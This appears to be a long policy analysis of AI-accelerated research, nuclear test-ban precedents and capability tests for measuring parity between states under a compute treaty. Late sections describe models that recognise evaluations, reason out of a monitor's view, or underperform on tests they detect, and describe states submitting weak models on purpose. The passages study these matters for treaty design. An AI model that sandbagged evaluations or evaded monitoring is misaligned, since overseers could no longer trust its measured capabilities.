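Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must have sped up researchers if AI labour alone doubled Anthropic's pace. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Training compute did not speed up, so better methods had to supply the whole increase, and she estimates that they improved 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of that, or 4-fold to 9-fold. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks the figure may now be about 10-fold.

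Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption that research compute stayed on its old path. When AI makes researchers more productive, each experiment becomes more worthwhile, so the company has a strong incentive to buy or reassign chips to run more of them. Research compute could have grown faster even if training compute did not. If AI multiplies labour by some factor and the company multiplies research compute by the same factor, Greenblatt's formula attributes 55 percent of the acceleration to labour and 45 percent to compute. Applied to METR's 80 percent, that split attributes 44 percent of the acceleration to AI and 36 percent to compute.

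Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from incentives rather than from Anthropic's accounts. His calculation assumes that each additional chip costs the same, which he concedes is probably false. If the cost rises steeply, a company adds fewer chips and AI deserves more of the credit. A monthly record of how Anthropic divided its compute would settle the matter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed compute allocation as one of three public measures.

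The dispute greatly affects how much a chip cap would slow progress. By Greenblatt's weights, methods must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress without faster growth in training compute. If labour alone caused that speedup, labour rose 5.3-fold, and a cap on research compute would have changed nothing. If labour and research compute each rose 2.5-fold, a cap on research compute would have held methods to 1.7 times their old pace and overall progress to 1.4 times. Tadepalli therefore thinks his result favours rules that restrict research compute. An equal cap on all chips would be a looser restriction, since a state could still move chips from customers to experiments, though only once.

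### Whether the lead compounds

A state with a better model gets more research out of each chip for two reasons, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats separately. First, better technology lets a given amount of compute supply more AI research, for instance because the same work takes fewer operations. Second, it shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do. The second effect matters more when human work is the bottleneck, because more copies of a model cannot help with a task that none of them can do.

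METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

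Fable 5 was available by mid-July 2026, about five months after Opus 4.6 appeared in February. That gap is within the range of measured lags between the best American and Chinese models. If the 1.8-fold advantage held for all research labour, and both states had the same research compute, the leader's methods would improve 1.4 times as fast. If the follower's methods improved 6-fold a year, the leader's would then improve about 12-fold, as in the breakout model's case where a threefold head start becomes twelvefold after two years. But the 1.8-fold figure comes from a single task with a clear score, which is weak evidence that the advantage extends to all research labour.

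The calculation also ignores the fact that the leader has already found the easier ideas. The model by Whitfill and colleagues can include this. In the version with labour, the growth rate of efficiency A is proportional to

A^(−β) (E^(1−α) L^α)^λ,

where α is the weight of labour, and β (how much harder ideas become to find) and λ (the return on research) are as before. Suppose E is the same in both states and AI does nearly all the labour. If the labour that a chip supplies grows as A^φ, the growth rate is proportional to A^(αλφ − β). When αλφ is larger than β, the state that is ahead also improves faster, and its lead compounds. When it is smaller, the follower improves faster and gradually catches up.

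With Greenblatt's value of 0.55 for α, the weight of labour, and the earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, φ must exceed 1.9. Each doubling of efficiency would then have to multiply the labour per chip by almost four, or by three if labour has a weight of two thirds. At 6-fold yearly progress, efficiency would roughly double in the five months between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, and in the pilot the labour per chip rose by a factor of 1.8 between the two models. Cotra's tenfold speed-up of researchers would be a factor of only 2.4 per doubling, even if it had all come within one year of 6-fold progress.

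These figures suggest that an efficiency lead would shrink slowly if both states had equal numbers of chips, but λ/β is poorly known. If its true value were twice as high, the threshold would fall to 1.9 per doubling, very close to the pilot's result. The pilot also measured people working with AI, and agents working alone might gain more from a better model because they would no longer wait for a person.

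Other limits come from outside the formula. The follower can learn the leader's published methods, and it can use similar agents in its own research as long as the leader sells its models or others publish comparable weights. This access kept the gap in ordinary research assistance to a few months in 2026. But only the leader's own researchers can use its unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration became hard to deny only when METR added the company's internal models.

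## The nuclear test ban as a case of equal limits and unequal know-how

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is probably the closest precedent for an agreement that sets the same limit for states with very different know-how. It bans every party from carrying out nuclear explosions of any size, but some parties had already learned far more from explosions than others when it opened for signature. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives these test counts for the five powers that had openly built arsenals by then.

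| | Atmospheric tests | Underground tests | Total | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 215 | 815 | 1,030 | 23 September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 496 | 715 | 24 October 1990 |
| France | 50 | 160 | 210 | 27 January 1996 |
| United Kingdom | 21 | 24 | 45 | 26 November 1991 |
| China | 23 | 22 | 45 | 29 July 1996 |

The United States had carried out 23 tests for every Chinese one. The ratio is only a rough guide to the gap in knowledge, because later tests often repeat earlier lessons and allies share results. Britain had carried out no more tests than China, but it ran all 24 of its underground tests jointly with the Americans.

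### What a test leaves behind

In a modern thermonuclear weapon, chemical explosives squeeze a plutonium shell until a chain reaction starts. A little hydrogen gas inside the shell fuses and strengthens the reaction, and the energy then compresses and ignites a second stage. The nuclear reactions take about a millionth of a second, and no laboratory can reproduce the whole process at full scale.

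During a test, instruments recorded the radiation from the device, and chemists later analysed the debris to work out how much of the fuel had reacted. Those measurements remain useful after testing stops because physicists check computer codes against them. A code divides the weapon into small cells and calculates how matter, heat and neutrons move between them. Some quantities, such as how far two layers of material mix, were too hard to calculate, so designers adjusted them until the code reproduced past tests. A code that matches hundreds of tests of many designs is more trustworthy on a slightly altered design than one that matches a few dozen.

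Designers also learned when to distrust the code by comparing their predictions with test results. In the early 1990s the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American designers and concluded that much of this judgement was unwritten and could disappear with the people who had it. A designer who was 30 at the last American test turned 64 in 2026.

### Stockpile Stewardship

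Congress set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program in 1993 to keep American warheads safe and reliable without nuclear explosions. It pays for experiments on parts of the problem and for computers that combine the results.

In 1997 the programme's fastest computer performed about a trillion operations a second. El Capitan, now in use at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, performs well over a million times as many. Physicists can therefore calculate some of the quantities they used to adjust by hand, although they still check the results against the old tests.

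Livermore also runs the National Ignition Facility, which fires 192 laser beams at a target containing a capsule of hydrogen fuel about two millimetres wide. In December 2022, the fuel for the first time released more energy than the lasers had delivered. These shots provide data on fusion under conditions that otherwise occur only in stars and weapons. Scientists also compress plutonium with chemical explosives in tunnels in Nevada, stopping short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* notes that the treaty does not prohibit such subcritical tests.

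The programme can answer questions about ageing. In 2006 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reviewed the programme's plutonium research and concluded that the cores of most American weapons would last at least a century. The programme is less able to show that a design will work if it differs greatly from anything the laboratories have exploded, because none of its facilities reproduces a weapon's full explosion. Designers therefore stay close to tested designs. The W93, a new American submarine warhead, is meant to draw on designs from the testing era. A state that has carried out 1,030 tests has many more such designs to choose from than a state that has carried out 45.

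### The last tests before signature

Negotiations began in January 1994, and two of the five nuclear powers kept testing during them. China tested twice a year in 1994, 1995 and 1996. France tested six times between September 1995 and January 1996. According to Hall (2026) in *30 years later*, both had announced that they needed more final tests, which strained the talks. China's last test took place on the day the conference reconvened for its closing session.

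In June 1996, India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference on Disarmament that the testing states had justified their tests as a way to complete new designs and collect data for computer simulation (*Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fortieth Plenary Meeting*, 1996). Jasjit Singh, an Indian analyst quoted by Outlook India, blamed the treaty itself, arguing that a final set of explosions was worth having because the treaty left non-explosive testing legal. The six tests added about 15 percent to China's total but only 3 percent to France's.

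The five powers also disagreed about whether to allow tiny explosions. The Acronym Institute, which followed the talks, reports that the United States proposed a limit equivalent to 1.8 kilograms of TNT. Britain would accept 40 to 50 kilograms, Russia wanted up to 10 tons, and France reportedly favoured 100 to 300 tons. China officially opposed any threshold. The low American limit caused general dissatisfaction because other delegations believed that American technology could extract considerable design information even from such small explosions.

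Any permitted yield would thus have been worth more to some parties than to others, and the negotiators eventually allowed none. Unequal learning continued anyway. In April 2025 a single shot at the National Ignition Facility released 8.6 megajoules, the energy of about two kilograms of TNT and slightly more than the limit the other parties had distrusted. The United States regards laser fusion as lawful, and few other countries could build such a facility. Scientists learn different things from a laser shot than from a small fission explosion, so the comparison of energies is of limited use.

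### India's objection

India had called for a test ban since 1954, but it wanted one that would stop all improvement of weapons. In January 1996 it asked for a treaty with no loophole for explosive or non-explosive work, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament Conference Hears Further Calls for Rapid Conclusion of Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996). By June it had refused to sign the draft.

On 20 August 1996, Ghose told the Conference on Disarmament that the nuclear powers no longer depended on explosions (*Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting*). Subcritical tests, lasers and simulations based on data from earlier tests, she said, would lead them to a fourth generation of nuclear weapons despite the ban. She compared the draft with the 1963 treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere when the leading powers could already test underground. She said a truly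 comprehensive treaty "should have fossilized the technology of nuclear weapons."

John Holum, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had given the American reply three weeks earlier. According to the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seventh Hundred and Forty Third Plenary Meeting* (1996), he said nobody could verify limits on non-explosive experiments, let alone on mathematical calculations. He also promised that stewardship would not enable the United States to build new types of nuclear weapons without explosive tests.

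India had motives besides the technology gap. It wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarming within a fixed period, and Ghose said India could not accept restraints on its own capability while others kept theirs. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, accused India of hypocrisy. He agreed that the ban should have covered more, but thought it would still constrain new types of weapons. India blocked consensus in Geneva, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September. Less than two years later India tested its own weapons, but neither the tests nor its other motives make its technical argument wrong.

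Thirty years later, no state has publicly fielded the fourth-generation weapons Ghose predicted, so her forecast looks exaggerated. Holum's promise has also held up poorly. The Trump administration has reversed earlier prohibitions on new warheads, according to nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), which reprints a Wall Street Journal article. The article also describes a fusion plant under construction in Albuquerque that would, by the end of the decade, expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast. Such testing is partly meant to check that new designs work as intended without an explosive test. The ban seems to have slowed and narrowed the improvement of weapons, and the state with the most data and money has had the most freedom under it.

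### Whether the ban helped or hurt the United States

Republican senators argued that the treaty would hold back the modernisation of the American arsenal and that adversaries would cheat undetected, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts. Some critics added that confidence in the weapons would fall as they aged and as experienced designers retired. In October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48; approval needed a two-thirds majority.

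Supporters of the ban have argued nearly the opposite, that it protects an American lead. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reported that specialists agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up in nuclear knowledge. One more explosion would add about 2 percent to China's total number of tests and 0.1 percent to the American total.

The two arguments are compatible because they concern different assets. Data and tested codes last, so a ban preserves a lead in them. Skill fades in every country that stops testing, and a state whose weapons depend on experienced designers can lose a lot. Stewardship was partly an attempt to train a new generation of designers through experiments and simulations instead of nuclear tests. Without a test, nobody can be sure how well that has worked.

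### Thirty years without entry into force

By September 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, but it takes effect only when all 44 states on a list in the treaty have ratified. Nine of those ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device this century, most recently in 2017.

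The treaty's monitoring network is already operating. The CTBTO, which runs it, reports that 307 of the 337 planned facilities are certified and that the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more (CTBTO, 2026). Inspectors cannot demand to visit a suspicious site until the treaty is in force.

In October 2025 Trump announced that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, quickly denied any plan to resume nuclear explosions, and none had taken place by late September 2026. In February 2026 a State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, said Trump had been referring to secret tests by Russia and China. The Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026) records his accusation that China had conducted an explosive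 test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields of hundreds of tons.

China denied the accusation. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an interview in which the country's ambassador in Vienna cited the findings of the monitoring organisation, the CTBTO. The CTBTO's network had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, far below the size at which it can identify a test, and the organisation said these data could not establish their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the accusation. In October the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) noted that independent confirmation was still lacking.

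DiNanno said that China had hidden the test by decoupling, or setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) cites a 2012 US National Academies of Sciences report that found a cavity in rock could reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton explosion would look like one of 8 to 15 tons. Seismologists who have recordings of earlier tests at the same site may detect explosions of a few tons, and a tester could not know in advance how well the cavity would work. On 30 September, the US nuclear weapons agency set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests, according to NNSA (2026).

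The value of a small secret test would depend on which state conducted it. According to the National Academies, explosions under 100 tons are useful for safety tests and simple low-yield weapons, while those between 100 and 1,000 tons could help improve more advanced designs. A state with a short test record has more left to learn, but a state with better instruments and codes learns more from each explosion, so it is unclear which would gain more if both cheated.

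If only one side cheats, the other is at a disadvantage. New Kerala's *US accuses China of yield-producing nuclear test, warns of 'intolerable disadvantage'* (2026) reports that in February a second State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, described the American position as an "intolerable disadvantage". The United States, which India accused in 1996 of profiting from the ban, now complains that the ban harms it. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, reported on 6 October that the Trump administration was pushing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites.

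### How far the comparison applies to chips

India's complaint resembles the argument that equal chip caps would lock in the leader, but the test ban is closer to a research freeze than to a chip cap. It barred every state from the most informative experiments, so a state with 45 tests had no lawful way to close the gap in test data. Developers under a chip cap could keep experimenting, and many of the past innovations that Barnett studied needed few chips. A follower could therefore catch up lawfully, but a leader could also pull further ahead.

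The test ban restricts the improvement of warheads but not their number, so China can make up for less refined designs by building more of them. DiNanno said China was on track to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Under a chip cap, a lagging state with inefficient methods could not compensate by buying more chips, so unequal know-how is a more serious problem there than under the test ban.

In the nuclear case, know-how improved existing arsenals but did not decide who could build a first bomb, whereas in AI, better methods could decide which state reaches a forbidden capability first. The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without ever having tested the design, and North Korea first tested ten years after the treaty opened for signature. The main obstacle for a new nuclear state is obtaining enough enriched uranium or plutonium, which even skilled designers need, though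 they can use less of it. China could live with less refined warheads because a modest arsenal can deter an attack, but nobody knows whether a state that came second to a dangerous AI capability would be similarly safe.

Holum's point about verification also holds for AI training methods. But the test ban did not limit computers, and the United States used them to get some of the information it had previously gotten from explosions. A chip cap would also restrict computing, although each state would keep the data and methods it already had.

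The French and Chinese tests suggest that while governments negotiate a cap, each side would have a reason to complete its largest training runs and store the results before the limit took effect. The test ban talks lasted about two and a half years. If AI training methods became 6 times as efficient each year for that long, they would be almost 90 times as efficient by the end, and a cap based on estimates from the start of the talks would be badly out of date before anyone signed it.

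## Capability tests as a measure of parity between states

A better training method improves a state's model without changing the number of chips counted under a cap. If two states use the same compute and one gets a clearly better model, its methods, data and researchers must together be better, even if nobody can say which made the difference. An agreement could therefore try to compare states by what their models can do.

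Capability tests have become more attractive as a measure of parity because compute is now a poorer guide to capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the loss curve that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published in December, relays Kaplan's view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run. The AI laws of California and New York use that threshold to define frontier models.

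### How ECI puts models on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) predicts scores from the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. A computer starts with all capabilities and difficulties at zero, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Suppose one model scores 80 percent on an easy benchmark and 20 percent on a hard one, while a second model takes only the hard one and scores 50 percent. The procedure places the second model higher and predicts that it would score more than 80 percent on the easy benchmark.

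Only differences between scores on this scale are meaningful, because adding ten to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The scores in the index vary in quality. Ho and colleagues combined results from Epoch AI's own tests, which it ran consistently, with outside results from testers who had often given different models different tools and instructions. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The hardest benchmarks probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well on them.

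A single number also hides specialisation. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the method explained an average of 71 percent of the variation. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Two states could have the same ECI score even if one was well ahead in the capability that the agreement forbids.

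### What a threefold lead looks like in points

The leader in the breakout example has a compute multiplier of 3. With the slope k of 0.168 that Ho and colleagues estimated, tripling the compute adds 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18 units of capability. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are 0.84 of these units apart, or 20 ECI points. A threefold lead therefore adds about 4.4 ECI points.

A difference of 4.4 points is roughly the size of the measurement error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0, with an interval of 149.0 to 157.0. It gives DeepSeek-V3.2, released ten days earlier in December 2025, a score of 144.6, with an interval of 141.4 to 146.7. If the two errors are independent, the true difference could be anywhere from 3.7 to 13.3 points, around a measured 7.4. With errors of that size, a measured difference of 4.4 points could reflect a compute multiplier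 as low as 1.2 or as high as 13. The leader would still break out in 5.3 months, but the follower could take anywhere from 6 to 19 months.

The interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is 13 points wide, more than twice as wide as DeepSeek-V3.2's, presumably because fewer results were available for Qwen3-Max. Governments that tested each other's models could do better, because they could run every test on both models under the same conditions. But more tests would not remove the bias that arises when only one developer tunes its models to public benchmarks.

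The same gap in points can also represent different amounts of time, depending on how fast scores are rising. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A seven-point gap equaled nearly a year of progress at the earlier pace and about half a year at the later one.

### Time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

METR's time horizon measures a model's capability in human working time, a unit that a diplomat could understand. METR has skilled people carry out a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes. Models then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a statistical curve relating each model's chance of success to the time people took, and the model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50 percent. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks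 that take a skilled person five hours.

The best models are hard to measure because the tests need tasks that these models sometimes fail, and such tasks now take skilled people days. If three people each had to complete a month-long task to establish its length, one data point would take three months of expert labour. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR had few very long tasks in its set and had often guessed their human times instead of measuring them. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

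Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measure in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, the uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 alone spans 13 months of progress, more than any of the average lags between American and Chinese models. The relation Ho and colleagues fitted between capability and time horizon implies that a threefold lead in efficiency would only double the horizon, a difference too small to detect with a measurement as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.6.

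Equal proportional increases in a model's time horizon also don't always reflect equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line, so the unevenness matters more for weak models than for frontier ones.

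Success at checkable tasks may be a poor guide to performance on the work that decides a breakout. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Choosing a research direction is a similar task, since nobody can grade the answer quickly. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from ECI with the length of tasks that models complete inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

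Naam's ratios are a stronger objection to forecasts than to comparisons between states. If American and Chinese models both did 30 times worse on real work than on tests, the ratio between them would be the same on real work as on tests. The test ratio would be misleading, however, if one country's developers trained more heavily on tasks that resemble the tests.

### Pachocki's proposal for limits on loss

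When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve in November 2026, he also proposed using pretraining loss to set limits. In Kaplan's summary of the proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to pass a limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. These limits would bind companies, but a treaty between states could use the same measure.

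Loss has advantages for this purpose. According to 机器之心, Pachocki argues that it summarises broad ability in one number and does not hit a ceiling as benchmarks do. It can point to abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, when some of the risk may arise. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 on its main test data. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November.

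A limit on loss would do less to establish parity. If both states trained until they reached the limit and then stopped, their losses would be equal by design, even though the leader would have used only a third as much compute. To compare their methods, inspectors would need to know how much compute each state had used. The same is true of a limit on ECI.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan supports sharing loss data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心 gives the figures from his charts, which show capability on Anthropic's AECI.

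| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is 12 points more capable. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to put a lower bound on capability but no upper one. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model is at least fairly capable, but a high loss does not show that it is weak.

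Developers can also make their loss look worse by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, adding a training objective, or testing on text in an unfamiliar format. These changes need not weaken the model after reinforcement learning. Kaplan assumes only that a hard limit would reward such choices, not that developers would cheat. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a higher loss costs the company almost nothing, whereas a developer that wanted a lower ECI score would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors.

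Kaplan's last objection concerns safety. A laboratory barred from improving its pretraining could give a smaller model much more reinforcement learning, and might even move some ordinary text prediction into that stage. He thinks this could be more dangerous, because intense optimisation amplifies any mistake in how the tasks reward a model, and Anthropic runs thousands of such training environments. As evidence, he cites four Claude models that went through post-training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

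Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan concedes that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. A stronger pretrained model poses a different danger because it can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning where a monitor could read it. OpenAI has found that the number of such problems grows as loss falls. Kaplan replies that the monitoring models will improve too. Which stage is riskier remains disputed, but the table is enough to rule out loss as the only measure of parity.

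Lorica notes Kaplan's point that laboratories held back by a loss limit could spend the time finding better ways to train, which also affects breakout time. In the breakout model, efficiency would keep growing at rate g while published losses stayed the same, so anyone who broke the limit later would start with better methods.

### Losses from two laboratories

The table lists a loss of 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.904 for GPT-4o. These figures don't show which model predicts better, because OpenAI used a sample of its own code, while Anthropic used its own data and units. Some text is easier to predict than other text, so almost any model will have a lower loss on a page of repetitive code than on a page of poetry.

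A model's average loss also depends on how its software cuts text into fragments. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage of 1,000 characters, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 200. If the first model's software cuts the passage into 250 fragments, its average loss per fragment is 0.8. If the second model's software cuts it into 200 fragments, its average is 1.0. The second model looks 25 percent worse, although it predicted the passage equally well. Dividing by characters instead of fragments solves this part of the problem and gives both models 0.2.

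No such correction exists for different test data, so both states would need to use the same text. Neither state's models can have trained on it, because a model predicts text it has seen in training too well. Private data would work only until they were shared. OpenAI can't send its code to Beijing for a fair comparison without giving the code away, and a Chinese laboratory that received it could then train on it. A mostly Chinese text would also favour models trained on more Chinese.

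Mowshowitz thinks scores from different laboratories needn't be comparable at first, because how loss changes within one family of models matters most. That may be enough to show whether a company is speeding up, but it cannot show which of two states is ahead. For that, a treaty would need text written after both models had finished training, with each side choosing half. The testers would also need the probability each model assigns to every token, which developers of closed models seldom give to outsiders.

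### Government tests of a rival's models

Governments already test foreign models without an agreement. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 a week after its launch in July 2026. One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model a known software flaw and checks whether it can build a complete working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

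Chinese models were at most eight months behind on a general index at the time. The larger gap in cyber skills shows how much a treaty would depend on the choice of test. The cyber result also shows that a government can usefully test a rival's model within days when the model is openly available. The Center for New American Security's *Red Lines* (2026), a think-tank report on Chinese AI, proposes making such testing routine, with the Commerce Department publishing a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release.

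The United States can test Chinese models much more thoroughly than China can test American ones. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American testers can download them, run them on their own computers and train them further. The leading American models are closed, so Chinese testers can only send questions through an account, which the company may block, and the company can see the questions.

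Even American officials see only what Chinese companies choose to release. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in the models' behavior and security. The committee wants to limit the use of these models in America, so it had reason to stress the dangers, but ordinary evaluations may miss such differences in any country's models. The committee also found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a Chinese model's good score is partly a measure of American methods.

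### The tested model and the next one

A test measures a model that exists, but breakout time depends on the model a state could train next, so states with equal scores can have very different breakout times. Suppose both states show models that took the same compute and have the same score. The follower finished its model yesterday, while the leader finished nine months ago and has done only research since. If methods become 6 times as efficient each year, the leader's are now 3.8 times as efficient as those it used to train that model. In the breakout example, the follower would need 10.2 months and the leader 4.4.

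Here the error comes from the model's age, and inspectors could partly correct for it if they knew when training ended. A method not yet used in any model would be harder to account for. A test of GPT-4o at its release in May 2024 would have given it a score of about 127. Eleven months later, OpenAI released o3, which had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 149. Most of the 22-point gain came from reinforcement learning, which no test of GPT-4o would have revealed. A method that works only in large training runs would be just as hard to detect in models trained under a low compute ceiling.

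A state can also have a better model and not show it. The clearest public example is in Anthropic's charts, where its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4 on AECI and its best internal model, from November 2026, scored 186.3. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7-point gap between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August. An internal model from September, at 181.8, was already ahead of Fable 5.2. The scale is not identical to Epoch AI's, but 6.9 points is more than the 4.4 that a threefold lead in efficiency would produce, so a comparison of only released models could miss such a lead.

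A capability test would be more informative if inspectors knew from chip records how many operations it took to train a model, a number outsiders now have to guess. Inspectors could then use the score to work out how efficient the training recipe was. A chip cap and a capability test would therefore be more useful together than either would be alone. The calculation would still leave out earlier models that had written the training data and everything researchers had learned since the training run began.

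### Reasons to score low

Companies today want their models to look good, so they test them with the best settings they can find. Anthropic's chart, for example, shows Claude models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's models in their public form, which makes GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 176.4 hard to compare with Fable 5.2's 179.4.

Under an agreement the incentive would reverse. A state would gain from a low score, because it might face inspections or have to stop training if its model came too close to the forbidden capability. It could submit an older model, test with poor settings or train the model to do badly on certain subjects. The model might also underperform if it detected the test, even if nobody had instructed it to. Kaplan's argument that a weak ECI score is costly applies to companies with customers, so it does not cover a secret government project.

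Testers can make deliberate underperformance harder to hide by looking for odd patterns, such as a model failing a simple task but passing a difficult one. They can also give the model some extra training on a subject and see whether its score jumps. Neither method proves that the model has no hidden abilities.

High scores are much more trustworthy than low ones, provided the questions are secret, because correct answers are hard to fake. A test can therefore establish a state's minimum capability. If the leader's model outscores the follower's, the follower's testers can conclude that the leader is ahead, but if the scores are equal, the leader may be equal or ahead.

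### What secure joint testing would require

The two governments would have to keep the model's weights secret, since anyone with a copy could run the model, and also the test questions, since a developer who saw them in advance could train the model on them. The tests would have to run on computers that both sides had inspected, probably in the territory of the state that owns the model and with no outside connection. Only agreed results would leave the test site, perhaps only whether a score was above a set level. Some test questions would reveal sensitive knowledge, since a good question about a cyber attack may disclose a security flaw that the other side does not yet know about.

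Inspectors would also have to check that they were testing the right model. They could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the model running in the declared data centres. To catch models that a state keeps to itself, the agreement would have to require states to report every large training run when it ends. Testers would need to examine the pretrained model as well as the finished one, with enough time and compute to find settings that bring out the model's full ability.

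Kaplan proposes something similar within companies. Besides loss, he would track a general capability score after training, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators with employee-level access would test unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to hosting such evaluators, according to 机器之心.

Chinese officials in an American laboratory, or American officials in a Chinese one, would be far less welcome than domestic evaluators. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence even in the assessment by METR, an American non-profit. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret. Inspectors from a rival state would need at least that right. Without it, their government could not tell a model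 that had passed the tests from one whose owner had withheld the evidence.

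## What inspectors could learn about research and know-how

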